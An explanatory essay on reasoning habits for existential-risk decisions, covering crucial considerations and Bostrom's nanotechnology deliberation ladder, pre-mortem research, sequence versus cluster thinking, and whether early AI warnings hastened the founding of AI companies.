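# Epistemic norms for reasoning about existential risk

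## What these reasoning habits are and why existential risk seems to need them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of the potential value of humanity's future. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the usual examples. People who work on such risks have to decide what to fund, build, publish or ban, and they rarely find out whether they decided well. Several writers have therefore proposed habits of reasoning for such decisions. One is to look for arguments that would reverse a plan before acting on it. Another is to turn intuitions into explicit models, with assumptions written down, usually as numbers, so that anyone can recalculate the conclusion. A third is to hold back from drastic or irreversible action while the stakes are high and the argument for acting is still new.

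This is old advice, and a surgeon or an investor could use all of it. The claim particular to existential risk is that people need it more, because trial and error, which corrects bad reasoning elsewhere, mostly does not work there.

### The basic terms

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists others that leave survivors, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a world dictatorship that nobody can end, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Her benchmark includes any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She specifies premature extinction because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway. The benchmark works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which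 some ethical theories leave in doubt, such as those that count only benefits and harms to particular people.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it is slightly more likely than not to rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.6 that it will.

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example of a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its expected value is

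0.98 × $10 − 0.02 × $1,000 = −$10.20,

so it is a bad purchase, although it pays out 49 times in 50. The same arithmetic explains why small changes in existential risk can matter so much. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive, before anyone counts future generations. Raising it by one in a million costs as many.

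The sign of an action is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative). A levee meant to reduce flood damage can have a negative sign. Yudkowsky reports research which found that dams and levees make floods rarer, but that people behind them then take fewer precautions and the average yearly damage goes up. For example, a hypothetical town that suffers a $10 million flood every five years loses an average of $2 million a year. If a levee cuts the floods to one every fifty years, but each now destroys $200 million of new buildings, the average loss rises to $4 million a year.

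People face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on, or justify, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. Two experts face it if one puts the chance of a permanent world dictatorship at one in ten, the other puts it at one in ten thousand, and both suspect they have missed the most likely route to it.

### Why trial and error fails here

People can't learn about the risk of extinction from repeated experience, because the first extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Even when a loss is survivable, a long run of good results can mislead. A bad financial instrument with a 98% chance of winning each round has an even chance of winning 34 rounds in a row (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50), and its buyer will think well of it until the loss comes. Yudkowsky quotes a 1962 study which found that residents of flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and prepared for nothing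 worse than the worst flood they remembered. He infers that people will tend to underestimate the risk of extinction too, since humanity has never experienced it. The nearest candidate is the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, long before written records.

Successful prevention gives almost no feedback either. Suppose a programme was meant to cut the yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of twenty years without one is about 82% (0.99²⁰) if the programme failed and about 90% if it worked. Someone who was initially 50% confident that it worked should therefore be about 52.5% confident after those twenty years. An existential catastrophe may also be hard to recognise even after it happens. Greaves points out that someone writing shortly after a dictator had taken over the world could not be certain that the takeover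 was permanent, and so could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe.

When feedback does come, people misread it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked whether a city was negligent for not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that could block and cause a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. Among people given only the information the city had at the time, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those also told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Warning a third group to beware of hindsight made little difference, as 56% of them still found negligence. As a result of this bias, people draw lessons that are too narrow. After the attacks of September 11, US regulators banned box-cutters from aeroplanes, but Yudkowsky complains that nobody drew the wider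 lesson about preparing for the unanticipated.

The stakes themselves may also impair reasoning. Yudkowsky observed that talk of human extinction seems to put people into "a different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child remarks that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. This was an anecdote, and no experiments specific to existential risk existed at the time. *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019) gives a similar account from staff of CFAR, a Californian organisation that has run reasoning workshops since 2012. One of them wrote that starting to take extreme AI scenarios seriously often disorients people more than losing a childhood religion does, and that they wonder whether they may still spend money on themselves or whether ordinary moral rules still hold. This account is also anecdotal, since the staff saw many such cases but had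 no comparison group. Experiments give little reason to expect high stakes to improve thinking. Some have offered participants as much as three months' salary for good answers, and incentives usually did not remove the errors.

Last, many actions could plausibly help or harm. In one sense, every action could. Greaves gives the example of helping a stranger across the road, which might change who is later born and so lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves argues that not helping might equally lead to one, so this possibility is no reason to leave the stranger at the kerb. The difficult cases have a specific argument on each side. For example, a public warning about engineered viruses may persuade governments to pay for defences, but it may also give an attacker the idea.

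Trial and error is still of some use in studying existential risk. Researchers can score short-range forecasts, count laboratory accidents and study expert error in neighbouring fields. For example, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Such evidence helps researchers judge how far to trust a confident calculation, but it is much less help in judging whether a particular plan for the next century would do more good than harm.

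### Where the habits came from

Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, published his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He reasons that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, so if somebody does it, "it will probably be by mistake". The chapter applies psychologists' findings on systematic errors of judgement to global risks, and two of its examples bear directly on the habits.

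In 1960 Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triplets. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted, and confidently announce the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21% of participants found it. Trying 1-2-50, which doesn't increase by two, would have shown that the guess was wrong. Looking for arguments that would reverse a plan tests the plan in the same way.

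In the other example, people overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen. If the events are independent, that chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events, each 10% likely, will happen, which is 52%. A plan to avert a catastrophe usually needs many steps to go right, while the catastrophe can happen in any of several ways, so both errors make people feel safer than they are. An explicit model that lists the events and calculates their combined probability guards against both errors.

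Bostrom gave a talk in 2014 on considerations that can overturn a plan's whole direction. Two years later, CFAR turned to the same audience, announcing in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (3 December 2016) that it would concentrate on the small groups of people tackling existential risk. Its staff believed that AI safety was limited more by "collective epistemology", roughly how people form and check beliefs together, than by a shortage of supporters. They saw little use in a "spreadable viewpoint" that people adopt without learning the argument for it. They had good reason for this even if they were wrong about the shortage, because a supporter who never learned the argument cannot notice when it stops holding.

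One reader worried that an organisation with AI safety as its explicit aim would press people to accept that AI safety matters instead of letting them think the question through. That is a fair worry, because whether to work on AI at all is the kind of question where a new argument might reverse the answer. Another reader, commenting on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, criticised its comparison with a driver who is unsure of the direction. The reader agreed that a driver who has resolved to go a certain distance before turning round gains nothing by going slowly, but pointed out that CFAR could go in several directions at once. The comparison is also limited because the driver can turn round. Uncertainty about direction is a weak reason to slow down on its own, and the case for holding back depends on some actions being impossible to undo.

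The 2016 announcement carried the slogan "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. In the December 2019 question session, someone asked whether CFAR had drifted towards personal growth and away from forecasting, which at least has objective benchmarks. A contractor for CFAR, speaking personally, agreed that it had mostly stopped teaching explicit forecasting. The contractor listed other skills in its place: coming up with hypotheses, noticing when one is confused, getting subtle intuitions across to other people, changing one's mind when evidence bears on a crucial consideration (one that would overturn a plan's direction), and, as a catch-all, staying sane while thinking about existential risk. The contractor would rather make AI safety researchers much better at any of these skills than make them much better calibrated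 (so that claims they give a 70% chance come true about 70% of the time).

The ranking is a guess about bottlenecks and isn't based on measurements. The contractor hedged it, saying that CFAR should plausibly move "somewhat backward" towards forecasting, partly because some of those skills would be easy to teach and partly in case CFAR's core assumptions were wrong. At least five of the seven core staff had trained their own calibration. The skills the contractor preferred are also harder to score, so if the guess is mistaken, CFAR would be slow to find out.

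### Norms of belief and norms of action

Some of these habits are norms of belief, which govern what credences to hold given the evidence, and others are norms of action, which govern what to do given those credences. Arguments about the habits go wrong when people confuse the two. Building models and searching for arguments that would reverse a conclusion are norms of belief. Holding back from a drastic step is a norm of action, and a person can follow it while remaining quite sure that the step would turn out well.

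In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a CFAR staff member said that "beliefs are for true things", and that other people may make requests of one's behaviour but not of one's beliefs. For example, people often reassure others that they won't drive drunk by professing a belief that drunk driving is dangerous. The staff member preferred to promise directly not to drive drunk, out of respect for law and custom, and to leave the estimate of the danger unchanged. Another comment in the session gave a norm only for action, which was to slow down before doing anything that would be unethical if done by someone without a world-changing project. The commenter believed only weakly that more people should adopt it.

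Suppose two biologists have found a way to alter a dangerous virus, and both are 90% confident that publishing it would do more good than harm. One wants to publish, and the other wants to wait because several colleagues are uneasy. More evidence about the virus may not settle this, since they already agree about the virus. The colleagues' unease could be evidence that should make both biologists less confident, or it could be a reason for restraint even if they remain 90% confident.

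A full procedure for the biologists would run in this order:

1. Search for considerations that would reverse the plan, such as the chance that the paper helps weapon makers more than vaccine makers.
2. Model the serious ones. Who could use the result, for what, and with what probability?
3. Compare the estimate with other people's forecasts.
4. Judge the sign of publishing, although most of its long-run effects are out of sight.
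5. Decide on timing. They can still publish next year a paper that they hold back now, but they cannot recall one that is out.
6. Check who else could act. If ten laboratories have the same result, the most optimistic of them can decide for all ten.
7. Check the means against a list of things they will not do, such as deceiving a regulator.

The check on means comes last because it can rule out a plan that has passed every other check. But the biologists need to write the list before they have a plan to defend.

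## Searching for considerations that would reverse a plan

The two biologists would first look for an argument that turns publication from a good idea into a bad one. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) called such arguments crucial considerations and tried to explain why people who care about the whole future keep encountering them. He described the talk as "very much a work in progress", and most of its advice is tentative.

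### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

A crucial consideration is an argument, idea or fact that would overturn a plan's direction rather than just adjust it. Bostrom's first example is a hiker with a map and compass who fine-tunes the heading and works out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the fine-tuning was worthless.

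Bostrom offers a narrower definition for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. A utilitarian keeps that standard fixed and pursues some high-level subgoal, such as faster medical research, believing it will increase total welfare. A crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of achieving the subgoal, though it need not switch that value between positive and negative. For example, insects are so numerous that, if they can suffer, a farming policy's effects on them might outweigh its effects on people. The informal definition is broader because it also covers arguments against utilitarianism that could overturn a plan.

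A crucial consideration component is an argument, idea or fact that has a substantial chance of playing a central part in reversing a plan, though it wouldn't reverse one on its own. For example, the large number of insects is a component for anyone who doesn't yet know whether insects can suffer.

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about one subgoal, pointing in alternating directions. Bostrom illustrates it with voting in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*. A citizen should vote to help the better candidate win. But one vote almost never decides an election, so the citizen should do something more useful. But the result affects millions of people, so even a one in several million chance of changing it makes voting worthwhile. But if the election is close, about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally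 good or voters' judgement is nearly worthless. His slides extend the ladder to ten rungs and leave an eleventh blank.

### The nanotechnology ladder

In his serious example, Bostrom considers whether people who worry about existential risk should want more funding for nanotechnology, which here means manufacturing with machines the size of molecules. Parts of the reasoning come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

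1. Fund it, because it could bring great benefits in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back then irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare.
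5. Fund it as heavily as possible, because almost nobody is preparing and serious preparation will begin only once a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower base and takes longer, which leaves more time.
6. Oppose extra funding, because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger from nanotechnology if it came first. Nanotechnology would not remove the dangers from either of them.
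7. Don't oppose extra funding, because nanotechnologists would resent it and other scientists would call it anti-science. A small group can hardly change national funding anyway, and would do better to befriend the scientists and work with them on safeguards.

To illustrate rung 5, suppose a crash programme would take 20 years if it began today, but only 10 if it began 15 years from now. Starting today brings nanotechnology five years sooner, but gives people 20 years to prepare during the project instead of 10. For rung 6, suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 1%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first, the probability is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%.

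Some rungs depend on checkable facts, such as who is ahead, whether anyone is preparing, and how long comparable projects took. Rungs 3 and 6 also depend on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If governments could ban a technology for good, both rungs would lose their support and rung 2 would look much stronger.

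Rung 7 doesn't rebut rung 6, because someone can accept that nanotechnology should come later and still think that a small group should spend its effort elsewhere. The verdict reverses because the question has changed from which outcome is better to what this group should do about it. Separating those questions would shorten some ladders. Still, Bostrom saw no reason to think that the seventh rung was the last, and the slides call the technology "X-Tech" because the same template fits other technologies.

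### Why such reversals are common

Bostrom suggests four reasons why someone who values the whole future encounters more crucial considerations than someone who wants a healthy family and a good career. One is that billions of people have tried to live ordinary lives and found out what works, while nobody has comparable experience of influencing advanced civilisations billions of years from now. Evolution may also have fitted human preferences to what people can achieve.

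The goal is also hard to understand. For example, the universe might be infinite and already contain infinite welfare, in which case it is unclear how any action could increase the total. Humanity may also be approaching a pivotal period, such as the arrival of superintelligence, and may be close enough to see some of what will matter but too far away to see what to do about it. This affects most people's personal plans less, because few of them value a billion years of life a million times more than a hundred. Finally, people may have only recently found the concepts needed to explore these questions, and discoveries may be coming quickly as a result.

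Bostrom does not test these possible explanations. If new concepts explain the reversals, reversals should become rarer as people work through those concepts. But if the cause is a lack of feedback, they could continue for as long as anyone plans centuries ahead.

### Signposts

Nobody can work through every consideration that might reverse a plan each time they make a decision. Bostrom compares the problem to chess, where a program cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores the resulting position with a simple formula based on pieces, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Economists similarly judge policies by income, employment, equality and the state of the environment.

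Bostrom's rough equivalent for the whole future is Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is only a rule of thumb. For example, someone who feared a future worse than extinction might accept slightly more existential risk to avoid it.

Maxipok is still hard to apply to a particular grant or law, so Bostrom looks for signposts. A good signpost is a quantity that meets two conditions: people have strong reason to know whether more of it is better, and they can see whether a given action would produce more of it. Expected value fails the second condition, since people know that more is better but that doesn't help them see which action yields more. The number of people in the lecture room is easy to count, but it fails the first condition because it is hard to say whether having more of them would make the world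 better.

| Would more, or faster progress, be better? | Bostrom's tentative answers in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Yes | Biological enhancement of human thinking; a longer lead for the front-running AI project; ways of keeping advanced AI under control; the effective altruism movement (people who try to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning); international peace and cooperation |
| No | Computer hardware; artificial intelligence; nanotechnology |
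| Probably no | Whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software); synthetic biology |
| Unclear | Economic growth; prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes |

Faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare, and would let people build it by brute force with less understanding of what they were doing. But someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy the world soon might want AI as soon as possible. It is also unclear whether preventing smaller catastrophes is good, because a small disaster may prompt safeguards against a large one. Bostrom even doubts whether a secretary's new mailing list in Oxford's computer science department does good overall. It saves everyone time, but its main effect on the long-run future might be to hasten AI.

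The table covers only signs. Bostrom deliberately set aside how much anyone could change these quantities, so a "yes" alone is not a reason to work on something. The signs may also change. Bostrom thought growth of the effective altruism movement looked "robustly good", but critics now blame some people in the movement for helping to start the AI race.

### A procedure for the search

Planners can combine Bostrom's concepts and a business planning exercise into a procedure. Suppose a foundation wants to fund laboratories that test sewage for new pathogens.

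1. Name the subgoal. Here it might be to spot a new pathogen within two weeks of its reaching a city. The standard that it serves, fewer catastrophic pandemics, stays fixed during the search.
2. List what would make success harmful. Assume that the laboratories work exactly as planned, and ask how the world could still end up worse. Governments might close their own monitoring programmes, or an attacker might study the published results to learn which pathogens go unnoticed.
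3. Ask informed opponents. Someone who knows the field and thinks the plan a mistake has probably met objections that its supporters have not. What is their best argument, and what evidence would change their mind?
4. Imagine that the plan has failed, and explain why.
5. Record unresolved fragments. An odd test result may mean nothing until somebody connects it with another fact, so write down what would make it important.
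6. Set a stopping point before starting. It could be a date, a budget, or a rule such as stopping when four informed critics in a row have raised nothing that would change the sign.

The fourth step is a pre-mortem. Klein (2007) proposed it in *Performing a Project Premortem* because people are often reluctant to voice doubts about a project during planning. The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone individually writes down possible reasons. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, who afterwards uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent member of a military software team pointed out that the program would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but had been reluctant to mention it.

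A pre-mortem cannot replace the second step. It would help the foundation find reasons why the laboratories might miss a pathogen, but it assumes that catching one is good. People looking for reasons to reverse a plan also need to imagine that it succeeded and that they regret it.

Organisations may have reasons not to write any of this down. In a paper on pre-mortems for the Atlantic Council (2017), practitioners warned that news of the exercise could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. Participants might also use it to weaken the plan, or delay the plan by trying futilely to remove every risk. The practitioners therefore ran their own pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This protects candour, but the group loses unfinished ideas that somebody else might have completed later.

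### Experiments on considering the opposite and on pre-mortems

Considering the opposite means asking, for example, whether one would trust a study as much if its results had come out the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this on two kinds of bias, in two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, people assessed new evidence on social issues, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This fits the drawbridge experiment, where a warning about hindsight made little difference. People seem to do better with a specific task than with an appeal to be objective.

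In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) applied the same technique, considering the opposite, to anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. An anchor brings supporting evidence to mind more readily than contrary evidence, and they concluded that considering the opposite compensates for this. Their finding matters to anyone who already has a favourable estimate of a plan when they start searching for considerations against it.

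The research on pre-mortems is thinner, as Collins points out in a review, *The premortem*. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington to support the technique, writing that imagining an event has already happened improves the ability to "correctly identify" reasons for it by 30%. Collins notes that the researchers found about 30% more reasons but never assessed their quality.

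Veinott and colleagues later asked 178 university students, in five experimental conditions, to evaluate a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza. Imagining that the plan had failed (a pre-mortem) reduced confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed (a pre-mortem), some imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most in the pre-mortem group (d = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing one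 in a group, but it was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only in people who were overconfident. Explaining an imagined event tends to make it seem more likely, whether or not it is, so a pre-mortem might also lower confidence in a good plan. An experiment by Gallop and colleagues measured the quality of the reasoning more directly. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem, and gave it 45 minutes to find risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which technique each team had used then scored the results. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also found more of the surprising risks from the historical case behind the scenario, which is the most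 relevant result for finding overlooked objections. The experiment had only about twenty teams, so it needs repeating.

Teams can identify a problem without changing their plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet surprisingly few teams scaled their designs back. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US energy facilities, reported more favourable results. Its members reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. However, all the projects used pre-mortems, so the review had no comparison group.

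None of these experiments asked participants to discover that a successful plan would do harm. The results are a good reason to include a pre-mortem in the search, but only indirect evidence that the whole search will find crucial considerations.

### How far one new argument should move a plan

Suppose the foundation values its sewage laboratories at +100 in some unit, and then somebody argues that the laboratories would mainly help attackers. If the argument is right, their value is −300. Someone who simply accepted the argument would adopt that figure. Someone who gave it a credence of 30% would calculate 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−300) = −20. The plan would then look slightly bad instead of disastrous, and lowering the credence to just under 25% would make it look good again.

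People tend to change their estimates radically when they meet a radical new argument. Bostrom advises them to discount that change further, because such arguments keep turning up and the next one may point the other way. The slides mention quiescence search, a method by which chess programs keep calculating through an exchange of pieces. A score taken just after one side captures a queen is misleading if the other side is about to recapture. Likewise, an estimate made just after hearing a crucial consideration may be misleading.

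Bostrom gave no formula for the discount. The following is an original illustration, with assumed numbers, and does not come from Bostrom or any other source. Suppose the number of serious arguments still undiscovered follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Suppose also that each argument independently reverses the sign of the plan with probability q. The number of reversals then follows a Poisson distribution with mean mq. The present direction survives if that number is even, since two reversals cancel out:

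P(survives) = e^(−mq) × (1 + (mq)²/2! + (mq)⁴/4! + …) = (1 + e^(−2mq))/2.

If we expect one more argument on average, and each argument has a 30% chance of reversing the sign (m = 1, q = 0.3), there is a 77% chance that the sign ends up the same as it is now. That chance falls to 58% if we expect three more arguments (m = 3, q = 0.3).

If the plan gains 100 when its direction is right and loses 100 when it is wrong, its expected value is 100 × e^(−2mq), or about 55 in the first case and 17 in the second. A foundation that has to spend the equivalent of 30 on the plan should go ahead only in the first case, although the present direction is more likely right than wrong in both. In this model, if we ignore the plan's cost, finding every remaining argument before acting would be worth at most 23 in the first case and 42 in the second, because it would prevent a loss of 100 in 23% or 42% of cases.

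The probability that the latest verdict survives never falls below one half, so the model gives no reason to act against that verdict, only to be less confident in it. This result assumes that the search so far has been fair. Real arguments are seldom independent, and nobody knows m or q. The nanotechnology ladder doesn't help estimate q, because Bostrom picked arguments that reverse the verdict.

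### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A deeper disagreement is whether an uncertain argument should be able to dominate a decision at all. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two styles of reasoning in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts whatever follows from combining the guesses in a single model. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs the conclusions they lead to. A perspective gets little weight if its conclusion would probably change with more information, however large the benefits it predicts.

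Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each and then corrects for doubts. He cuts the vaccination estimate by 50% for possible errors and by another 50% for doubts about competence, which leaves a quarter of it. He cuts the space estimate successively by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% for its weaknesses, which leaves one part in 8,000. These corrections favour vaccination by a factor of 2,000, but if the original space estimate was a million times higher, the corrected one is still 500 times higher.

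A cluster thinker may do the same calculation and count it as one reason to choose the space charity. Expert opinion, the better organisation and the better record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker chooses it because they trust these reasons more than the calculation.

Karnofsky thinks that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, partly because one bad guess can ruin a long chain of estimates. For example, the economist Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics has ten steps, each with a probability of 50% to 80%. At 65% each, all ten hold with probability 1.3%. If the correct probability for one step were one in 100,000, the total would fall to about one in five million. Overlooking a condition causes the same kind of error, and usually makes unconventional plans look better than they are. Karnofsky also argues that good forecasting systems combine several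 models and limit the influence of any model whose output differs wildly from the rest. Expert opinion can also help, because it suggests which way arguments one hasn't thought of would point.

One objection to cluster thinking is that it makes a correct argument too easy to ignore. The weights it gives to arguments are hard to state and harder to check, and a cluster thinker can always reply, as Karnofsky sometimes does, that an argument has no visible flaw but still deserves little weight. Karnofsky recognised this danger from experience, after at first resisting several ideas that later seemed extremely important, including arguments about which global catastrophic risks are most worrying. These ideas had looked like naive chains of logic, but people had investigated the links more thoroughly than Karnofsky realised.

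Karnofsky's compromise is to use sequence thinking to generate and examine ideas, and cluster thinking to choose between options. This suits a search for crucial considerations. While searching, people should follow a strange argument to its conclusion, because limiting its weight at that stage would stop them noticing that it reverses the plan. When deciding, they should ask how much checking the argument has survived. An opponent of the sewage laboratories could then change the foundation's mind by finding independent evidence that attackers use such data, even though nobody had found a flaw in the original argument.

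### The record of past reversals

To estimate how often new arguments reverse plans, we would need a list of the arguments people have examined, including those that changed nothing. No such list seems to exist, and the available examples are mostly memorable reversals, since people rarely talk about plans that survived scrutiny. A medieval philanthropist who wanted to benefit the distant future might have paid to spread Christianity, without suspecting how much good early support for science would do. A campaign that persuades people to give up beef may increase the number of animals killed if they eat chicken instead, because it takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat of one cow. Such examples alone can't establish how common reversals are, though some writers infer from them that nobody can tell which actions help in the long run.

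The most important example for existential risk is the claim that early warnings about AI helped lead to the founding of the companies that now build it. Yudkowsky was among the first to give such warnings, and according to the Indian newspaper DT Next, in 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Alton, in *The end is nigh*, writes that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Alton also repeats Altman's remark, but this adds no independent testimony.

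OpenAI's founding may have depended on a few people. Altman told Bloomberg, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), that "people were afraid to talk to me" in 2014 because of the plan to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. In remarks published by Barchart, he recalled coming very close to not starting the company and called the decision in 2015 "kind of coin flippy". Because so few people took the idea seriously, persuading one or two of them could have made a large difference.

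Elon Musk, another founder, supported OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He now thinks that founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the group that started Anthropic, accelerated the race he had hoped to slow. The original reasoning resembles rung 3 of the nanotechnology ladder, the argument that responsible people should build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway.

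Some evidence points the other way. Altman and Musk are rivals recalling events from years earlier, and each has reasons to tell the story his way. Altman also remembered that DeepMind "seemed impossibly far ahead", so OpenAI did not start the race from nothing, though Yudkowsky had also helped DeepMind. Many of the advances behind modern AI came from people with other aims. For example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design used in today's language models, while working on machine translation. Somebody would probably have built large models eventually.

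Even if the warnings did bring AI forward, it is unclear whether they did more good than harm. Without them, the race might have begun later, with faster computers, moved more quickly, and involved fewer people who had thought about the dangers. On the other hand, companies founded partly out of concern about AI may have drawn more talent and money into making it powerful than into making it safe. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by henryaj, begins with the journalist Dylan Matthews, who regrets having been so wrong about AI after attending an effective altruism conference in 2015. Its title raises the possibility that the warnings could have been accurate and still have done harm.

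There is good testimony that the warnings influenced the founders. The evidence on how far the warnings brought AI forward is much weaker, and there is no reliable way yet to tell whether they raised or lowered the total risk. The second step of the procedure might have exposed the problem early. If a campaign persuades ambitious people that AI will be enormously powerful, some of them will want to build it. This is easy to see in hindsight, but no new technical facts were needed to see it at the time.

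### How the search goes wrong

Some people never stop searching, because each consideration they find suggests another. They have in effect chosen to do nothing, without comparing that choice with the plan. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what would be lost by delaying and what one could still learn, and a stopping point at least forces someone to weigh the two.

Other people stop looking for considerations once they like the answer. Suppose someone wants to fund nanotechnology, but the latest argument is against it. They decide to consider up to five more arguments and to stop as soon as the verdict becomes favourable. If each argument has a 30% chance of reversing the verdict, they will get the answer they want with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, whether or not funding is a good idea. This can happen even if their reasoning at each step is sound. To avoid it, they need to examine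 as many arguments after a welcome verdict as they would after an unwelcome one. A colleague with no stake in the plan is better placed to decide when they have done enough.

People can stop adjusting the guesses in an explicit calculation at a convenient moment just as easily as they can stop looking for arguments. Karnofsky observes in his post for GiveWell that people have to guess many of the most important numbers, and that it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wishes.

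People may also favour an argument because it is clever. In the voting ladder's parody of this, the voter decides at rung 7 that having worked through six rungs proves exceptional judgement, and hopes at rung 10 that friends will admire the intricate case for staying at home. Among people who enjoy arguments, a surprising reversal gets more attention than a dull confirmation, so they will tend to hear about reversals more often than the reversals merit.

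Karnofsky's partial remedy is to require stronger support for arguments with stranger practical implications. This would have done harm in 2014, when Altman found people afraid even to discuss AGI and it would have been easy to dismiss the idea because it sounded mad. The rule works better for deciding whether to act on an argument than whether to investigate it. A foundation that hears a strange argument against its sewage laboratories can pay someone to check the premises before deciding whether to cancel the laboratories.

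## Turning an intuition into an explicit model

Someone who has finished searching for arguments usually has an intuition about how they add up. The intuition may be a good guide, especially if it comes from long experience, but other people can't check it, and the person who has it often can't say which fact would overturn it. Turning the intuition into an explicit model shows what it depends on.

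### The procedure

Suppose a biologist feels that a laboratory accident is bound to start a terrible pandemic sooner or later. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. State the intuition as a claim that could be false. "Laboratories are dangerous" is too vague to be wrong. "An accident at a laboratory will start a pandemic" is not.
2. Fix the outcome and the date. The biologist might choose a pandemic that begins before 2050 and kills at least a million people.
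3. Ask what would change the feeling. If it would fade on learning that escaped viruses hardly ever infect anyone outside the building, the model needs a step for how viruses spread after an escape.
4. Split the claim into conditional steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. Here a dangerous virus escapes, then it spreads widely, and then it kills a million people.
5. Assign a range and a best guess to each step. The biologist chooses 50–95% for an escape (best guess 80%), 2–30% for wide spread (10%) and 10–50% for a million deaths (25%).
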